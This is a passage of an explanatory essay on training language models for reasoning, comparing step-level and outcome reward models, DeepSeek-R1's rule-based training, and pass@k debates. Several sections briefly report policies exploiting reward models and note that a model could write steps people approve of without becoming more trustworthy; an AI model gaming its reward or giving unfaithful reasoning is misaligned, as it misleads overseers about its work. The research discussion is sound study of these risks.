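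Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on the step labels and another on final answers. For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions, and each reward model selected one. They compared these selections with a simple majority vote, which takes the most common final answer.

| How the system chose among 1,860 solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% |
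| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The same model wrote the solutions in every case, so the differences come entirely from how the system chose among them. The step-trained reward model led to about a fifth fewer failures than the outcome-trained one. Its lead grew with the number of solutions, so it seems to have been less likely to rate wrong solutions highly. It also did best on 234 newer questions from school science and mathematics exams, choosing correct solutions for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model.

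One problem that labellers saw shows why step labels help. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. With x as the numerator, a correct solution writes x / (3x − 7) = 2/5, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Suppose a model instead expands 2(3x − 7) to 6x − 7 and gets x = 7. Checking the final answer shows that the solution is wrong, but not which line contains the error. The reward model has to infer that from many such examples, and may learn to give a low score to a correct line that happened to appear in bad solutions. Step labels mark the two equations before the mistake as correct and the expansion as the error.

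Step labels matter more on hard problems. If 95 of 100 solutions are wrong, marking another one wrong adds almost no information, but locating its first mistake is still useful. The researchers stopped labelling at the first mistake, so labelling took people about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key.

A single mistake also lowers a solution's score sharply, because the reward model multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, but if one of them falls to 0.2, the score drops to 0.16.

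The main comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The step-trained model learned mostly from convincing wrong answers, while the outcome-trained model learned from a random sample about ten times as large. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They used the large step-trained reward model to label the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data, and choosing convincing wrong answers made it about 2.6 times more data-efficient.

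Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In the second experiment, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better when the number of both increased.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better verifier feedback provides an eightfold compute-equivalent gain, which seems to be based on this experiment. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, that gain is equivalent to about three times the parameters, compared with thirty times for the verifier. The estimate also excludes the work of the people who labelled 800,000 steps.

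### Limits of step labels

Paying people to label each step is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. In one approach, a model finishes the solution many times from each step, and how often it reaches the right answer determines the step's label. These labels are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

Step-trained reward models also don't transfer reliably. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing models of this kind typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models asked to criticise a solution step by step. This fits the mixed results Hou and colleagues found outside mathematics. Wilhelm and Kao's figures show how much of a training budget a step-scoring model can use.

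Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy is trained to score highly on a reward model built from step-by-step feedback. *VeriGate* (2026) reviews later work in which policies raised their scores by exploiting the reward model's faults, without reasoning any better. It concludes that relying on such a model as the main reward is risky.

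### Training on correct answers alone

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left trained reward models out of its reasoning training because it had found that policies exploit them in long runs, whether the reward models score steps or final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied GRPO to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. Fixed rules determined the reward by checking whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

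The model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions in each, more than 5 million in total. With no change in parameter count, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem. With a majority vote, it reached 86.7%.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues needed 1,860 attempts per problem to solve 78% of an easier test. R1-Zero solved the same share of AIME problems with one attempt each and no step labels, so step labels are not necessary for strong results in mathematics. The comparison doesn't show that outcome supervision is better, because DeepSeek used a newer base model and far more reinforcement learning, and did not run the same training with step labels.

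Some of the computation previously used for many attempts now went into longer answers. R1-Zero's reasoning grew steadily during training to hundreds or thousands of tokens, as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches. Comparing models by parameter count alone leaves out this extra computation.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could gain as much from the same kind of training. It compared reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model with distillation, in which a small model imitates the answers of a larger one. It distilled the much larger R1 by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples selected from R1's output. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that the distilled models did better than the small models trained directly with reinforcement learning.

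This result is useful to a company that wants a cheap, capable model, but it is weak evidence that method can replace size, because someone first had to build the large model. The same problem applies to Zephyr, which was trained with help from GPT-4. The direct comparison suggests that reinforcement learning on correct answers works better when the base model is already strong. Similarly, RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* says that several sources suggest this training became practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

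### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the trained model solves it nearly every time, the training may have taught something new or only made a rare success common. Researchers separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

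1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 9 | 52% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts and can eventually solve both problems.

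*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Throughout the tests, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME problems, two other trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind with more attempts.

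Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems they checked, but they checked only a handful of AIME problems. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

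The researchers conclude that this training draws out solutions the base model could already produce, and that distillation can add new ones from the teacher. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, which gave similar results. With all six, the trained model solved far fewer problems in a single attempt than the base model could solve in 256 attempts.

On this reading, the base model sets the limit on capability, and feedback determines how much of that capability a user sees in one answer. This would also explain the 2021 verifier's results, since the 6-billion-parameter model often produced a correct solution among its 100 attempts and the verifier had to select it. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same narrowing in ordinary fine-tuning. As they repeated the training data, accuracy on one attempt kept improving while the share of problems solved in 100 attempts fell.

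The narrower range of solutions matters less to most users than it may appear. Someone who asks a question once gets a single attempt, which is what pass@1 measures. Benefiting from a higher pass@256 requires 256 times the computation and a reliable way to recognise the right answer. The narrower range matters more for research problems, where one success in many attempts may be enough.

Later work disagrees on whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) supports Yue and colleagues with preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens existing abilities, while supervised fine-tuning changes the network more and replaces old skills with new ones. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, reply that reinforcement learning can discover new reasoning if it teaches a model to chain together basic skills it already has. They add that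 models that have only become more consistent often do poorly on harder competitions such as AIME. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can add reasoning ability, in its case when training follows a curriculum, with problems in a planned order.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem needs 10 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts, so someone who sampled enough attempts would say it already had the ability. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. With 30 such steps, the base model would succeed about once in a billion attempts and the trained model about once in 24. Training has again only made a possible answer more likely, but in practice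 no one could have obtained that answer from the base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random text would contain a solution, which is why they limit their tests to about a thousand attempts. Their result is therefore most convincing for short problems and is weaker evidence about long tasks.

They also studied models with fairly modest training, including one programming model that had learned from only 12,000 problems. They suggest that longer training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, might produce new abilities.

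### Higher limits and faster progress

A short experiment can mislead in the opposite way, because the method that is ahead early may not have the highest limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) separates the two by fitting a curve to accuracy during training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting accuracy and A the limit that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply accuracy rises around that point.

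Suppose two methods start at 30% and both have B = 1. The first has a limit of 60% and is halfway there after 1,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). The second has a limit of 70% but needs 4,000 hours to get halfway.

| GPU hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 38% |
| 8,000 | 57% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 hours would choose the first method and end up 8 points lower after a long run.

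The study found that methods differ in the best performance they can reach, while many details, such as how the loss is averaged or the order in which problems appear, mostly change how quickly a model reaches it. The researchers combined existing techniques into one recipe and used it in a run of 100,000 GPU hours. A curve fitted to the early part of that run closely predicted the final results. This is useful for comparing methods from shorter runs, though one well-predicted recipe doesn't guarantee that others will follow their curves.

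The finding about problem order does not necessarily count against the case for curricula, because it concerns A, the limit on average accuracy, while the dispute with Yue and colleagues is about which problems a model can solve at all.

Using a larger model also raised the limit. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that, in the same study, a larger model matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model. Even so, it suggests that developers who plan long reinforcement learning runs have more reason to start from a large model.

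### From correct answers to preferred ones

An automatic check for correctness doesn't depend on a rater's patience, knowledge or liking for long answers, but people also care about things a program can't check. R1-Zero's answers were often correct but hard to read, and they sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek built R1, the version meant for general use, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered the model's performance on reasoning, a small alignment tax that DeepSeek accepted because people preferred the result.

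For writing, advice and safety, DeepSeek went back to trained reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its own DeepSeek-V3, with chosen and rejected answers of similar length. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that more steps could lead the policy to exploit them. R1-Zero, by contrast, had trained on fixed rules for 10,400 steps. So a developer can't expect the gains seen in mathematics just by running preference training for longer. Some researchers are trying to extend the approach to long answers by rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable, but a person or another model still has to supply the reference.

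Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision benefits alignment because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. In their experiment it also improved the results, which they call a negative alignment tax. That description is fair for mathematics, but they did not measure honesty or harmlessness. Uesato and colleagues also point out that the steps a model writes need not reflect the computation inside the network. A model could learn to write steps that people approve of without becoming more trustworthy.

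Judging the steps is not always better than judging the outcome. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the outcome was the more reliable evidence because customers could not check what the assistant told them, whereas a mathematics labeller can check every line. Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. The shopping results add the condition that the people judging the process must be able to tell when a step is wrong.
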